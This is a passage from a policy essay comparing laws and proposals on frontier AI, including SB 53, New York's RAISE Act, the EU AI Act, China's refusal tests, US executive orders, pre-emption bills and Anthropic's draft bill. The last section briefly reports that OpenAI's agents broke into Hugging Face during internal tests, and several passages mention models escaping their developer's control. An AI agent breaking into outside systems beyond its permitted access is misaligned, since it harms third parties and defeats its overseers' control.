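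OpenAI can foresee both of these cases, so calling harm "foreseeable" doesn't distinguish them. In ordinary product cases, courts often ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. The AI LEAD Act's standard of "reasonable care" suggests a similar test. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicts that the bill will set back American AI and the economy. For a chatbot, the test also has to count the lawful answers a safer design would block, which a jury may easily forget when considering one victim's death.

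A rule based on what the company actually knew would be narrower, but it would give companies a reason to look less for dangerous conversations. OpenAI's staff learned about the suspect in British Columbia because the company had looked for them. Congress could reduce that problem by protecting companies that run specified checks and promptly report credible threats, and reserving the heavy penalties for those that hide what they find. Congress would then have to define which checks are good enough, which would mean regulating model providers in advance.

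## Which approach have governments chosen for the most capable models?

Most laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, require the developer to study how its model could contribute to a disaster, publish a plan for preventing one, and report serious incidents. These laws do not punish users or forbid particular answers. The developer usually decides what the model refuses and who may use it.

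| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Main target | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those with revenue above $500 million | Training a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Company | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Much the same as California | Company | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
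| EU AI Act, duties on systemic risk | Providers that offer such models in the EU | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 calculations | Capability | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea, AI Framework Act | AI businesses | Training above a threshold set by decree | Capability | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring an order |
| China, generative AI rules | Providers serving the public in China | Offering the service | Information | Orders to correct or suspend the service |
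| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies (developers may volunteer) | Hacking ability in classified tests; use of AI in a break-in | Capability and use | None for developers; existing criminal penalties for hackers |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Nobody legally; six companies signed | Signing | Company | None |

### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they test for and address catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

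SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The model also has to contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Ordinary criminal misuse falls far below this threshold, and California leaves it to criminal law. Losses in the 2025 FBI complaints that mentioned AI totaled about $893 million, which would be below the $1 billion threshold even if a single incident had caused them all.

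Hacking meets the definition only if the model carries out the attack without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directs the model through each step may therefore fall outside it, however much damage results.

SB 53 also doesn't require developers to plan for their models giving out information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, such as a library book. This exclusion makes a version of uplift part of the law, but it probably doesn't cover coaching, such as advice on someone's failed experiment.

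The state can seek a penalty when a developer breaks its own framework. If a company promises in its framework to filter questions about nerve agents, the filter becomes close to a legal duty. But the company chose the filter and can later revise the framework, and a competitor could promise less.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

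### The EU's general-purpose duties

The EU AI Act puts stricter duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it as a criminal might, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

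A code of practice published in 2025 explains how providers should assess and reduce the risks of their models. Providers have to consider whether the model would make it much easier to carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, and whether it could enable large-scale, sophisticated hacking. They set levels of risk in advance, test the model against them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must not go ahead until they reduce it. To reduce it, they can filter the training data, train the model to refuse, block certain answers, or limit access to vetted users.

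The EU requires a result and lets the provider choose the restrictions to achieve it. The provider is also the first to judge whether the result is good enough, which is a weakness when a competitor is about to release a similar model.

The code binds only the companies that sign it, and the EU has since removed the European Commission's power to extend a code to everyone (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Meta declined to sign in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but have to show in some other way that they do.

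Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have the provider withdraw it from the European market. These powers let the Commission restrict what a model can do, but it has to use them on a particular model and can't simply issue a list of forbidden answers.

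The possible fines are also much larger than California's. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined 3% of that, or $300 million, compared with $1 million for each violation of SB 53.

### China regulates the answers

China is the clearest exception to the general pattern. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to prevent it from producing content such as calls to overthrow the state, promotion of terrorism, and pornography.

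A technical document from 2024 describes how to test for this. The provider needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. So the Chinese tests limit over-refusal, which none of the other laws in the table does.

Much of the forbidden content is political, which is the danger EFF warns about when it argues that chatbots need free-speech protection. The limit on over-refusal does not help government critics, because the authorities' rules determine which questions a model must refuse.

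The rules cover services in China. Someone in another country who downloads a Chinese open-weight model can remove whatever refusals its developer added.

### Washington's voluntary testing

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asks developers to cooperate and directs prosecutors to pursue hackers. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

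The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's analysis, notes that developers keep control over when they release a model. If officials learn that a model is dangerous, the order gives them no power to stop its release.

Thirty days is also short compared with the six months to a year that open-weight models take to catch up, though it might be enough to fix some urgent software flaws. The order sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can find these flaws and distribute fixes, and it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. These measures are close to Toner's idea of using a delay to prepare, but they do nothing about biological weapons.

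Companies may find it hard to stay out of the voluntary system. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn that those that do may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts. They also think the system could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

The order's section on prosecution tells the attorney general to give priority to existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. It applies to people who use AI to break into or damage a computer, or who use AI during a break-in to commit another crime. It doesn't cover a romance scammer who never breaks into a computer. The order creates no new offence and provides no extra money for investigators. If Nagin is right that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the sentence does, the instruction won't help unless investigators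 catch more offenders.

A series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems led to a second voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats.
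- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord includes an outside audit, which SB 53 doesn't require, but nobody can enforce the audit. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord also mentions possible future laws, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

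Neither the order nor the accord puts a binding limit on who may use a model. An earlier Commerce Department rule, announced in January 2025, would have come closer by requiring companies to get a licence to send the parameters of the most advanced closed models to much of the world. It exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law limiting access to frontier models.

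### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Governments elsewhere prohibit far more uses of AI than capabilities. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that influence AI policy but have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome.

A rule against using AI to infer people's political opinions from their faces would prohibit a use. A rule against any system that can copy itself would prohibit a capability, whatever the owner wanted the system for. An outcome prohibition forbids a particular harm, regardless of the system's design or anyone's intent.

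The researchers searched official legal databases and the websites of ministries and regulators, and read the original documents. They included laws, bills, guidance and national strategies that had appeared by 30 July 2026. They used AI to help extract much of the material, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

The imbalance is even larger among rules with legal force, at around nine to one. About half of the prohibitions on use are binding (roughly 45), compared with a fifth of those on capabilities (about 5).

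But governments that regulate use in this sense may still restrict AI companies, and they need not expect to prosecute criminals like fraudsters. Several of the EU's prohibitions on use, such as its bans on building databases by scraping facial images and on some real-time facial recognition, apply to companies and public authorities.

The survey also leaves out much ordinary criminal law. It counts a law written in general terms only if the text identifies a harm specific to general-purpose AI and extends to AI-made material or conduct. A country that prosecutes AI-assisted hackers under an old computer crime law may therefore appear to have no rule. As a result, the survey understates how much governments rely on punishing misuse.

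It excludes the United States and China, court decisions, companies' voluntary promises, and anything related to defence or national security. Because the researchers usually made one record for each section of a document, a long law with many narrow bans counts for more than a short law with one broad ban. They chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately and warn against generalising from them.

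Despite those limits, the gaps are informative. Only one of the 127 prohibitions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerned offensive hacking. The case for prevention is strongest for mass-casualty weapons, so one might expect more rules there. The shortage may be partly because many countries already ban biological and chemical weapons under laws that don't mention AI, and because security rules are often secret.

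More than half of the prohibitions (56%) don't specify who would detect violations. None sets a level of capability at which it takes effect, so a developer can't find out whether a model is legal by testing it before release.

Binding duties to test a model are just as rare. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing and verification, but only 6 of them are in binding law. They write in their summary that only the EU makes developers evaluate their models, but they also list South Korea in their detailed findings. Most of these governments depend on tests that companies choose to run or allow. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, can test a model if the developer agrees, but can't make the developer change it.

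### Should federal law replace state law?

Under the US Constitution, Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. Trump signed an order in December 2025 to counter state regulation of AI, but a president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to do it.

A June 2026 draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

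The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the bill's requirements depend on the developer's size and include independent audits and incident reports. The sponsors want one national standard instead of differing state rules.

A ban on state laws about "development" would roughly leave Congress to decide what developers must do, while states could still punish people who use AI to commit fraud or make sexual images. It is less clear whether states could regulate the information models provide. If a state required chatbots to refuse questions about nerve agents, its lawyers could argue that the rule covers a finished product, while a developer could reply that complying requires training the model differently.

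Pre-emption is easier to justify if the federal law is at least as strong as the state laws it replaces. One national audit could protect people better than several state disclosure rules, and would cost developers less. But if Congress passes a weak law, or one that soon goes out of date, states can't add the missing protections.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Critics raised this objection in October 2026, when Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

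Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. Outside evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The bill would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

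Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects to the court procedure. The judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the bill doesn't mention the harm from leaving the model available, which is the other side of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. The objection is a little too strong, because the government would have to prove a risk of mass death or enormous damage before the judge considered the harm from blocking the model.

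The requirement that the risk be imminent is harder to defend. Someone who gets help with a pathogen may need months in a laboratory, so an attack could be far off when the developer wants to release the model. If the model has open weights, a court that waits until the danger is imminent will be too late to recall the model.

The procedure has a legal advantage because it makes the government go to court and justify the restriction, much as *Freedman v. Maryland* requires when officials want to stop a film. A law that let an agency block models by itself would work faster but be easier to challenge.

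Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic said in response to the criticism that its wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

### Regulating the company

Most of these laws apply to models or developers based on the amount of computation used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argue that this amount is a poor guide to danger. In September 2024, shortly before the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering. It was better at coding than many frontier models but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

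The calculations are also hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training material for another, or restart a failed training run from an earlier point, and lawmakers have to specify whether that work counts toward the threshold. Companies will also have a reason to stay just below it. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer among the most capable.

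Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore apply the law to companies that spend a very large amount on AI research, much as financial regulation applies to banks as institutions. Regulators could then examine everything the company does, including how it protects its research secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. They don't think this should replace every rule on models and uses, and they accept that society may need new laws on particular kinds of misuse.

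This approach suits the small group of companies at the frontier, but it would not cover a cheap model from a small developer. If Toner is right that the cost of any given ability keeps falling, such a developer will eventually be able to build what only the largest companies can build today. A spending threshold gives governments time to learn about a new danger but can't contain it permanently.

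SB 53 partly follows the same idea by reserving most duties for companies with high revenue. But it still covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so a rich company's model trained with fewer can be exempt even if it is just as capable as one the law covers.

### Banning systems with certain traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also ban systems with listed "precursor" traits regardless of what their users intended, which makes it the purest capability restriction among these proposals.

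The magazine *Reason* objects that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Any list of traits risks this, because abilities such as writing software are common and useful. A shorter list would be easier to defend, and in November Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That might slow the development of more dangerous models, but it wouldn't stop people from misusing existing ones.

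### Models that nobody has released

Rules that begin when a company releases a model can miss what happens before then. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), published by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models that happen out of public view.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, so a filter on public answers couldn't have prevented the break-in. The June order wouldn't necessarily help either, because it provides for 30 days of government access before a planned release, and a company that keeps a model for its own use may never plan to release it.

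SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send summaries to the state. But it excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, so it does little to address how federal agencies use the same models.
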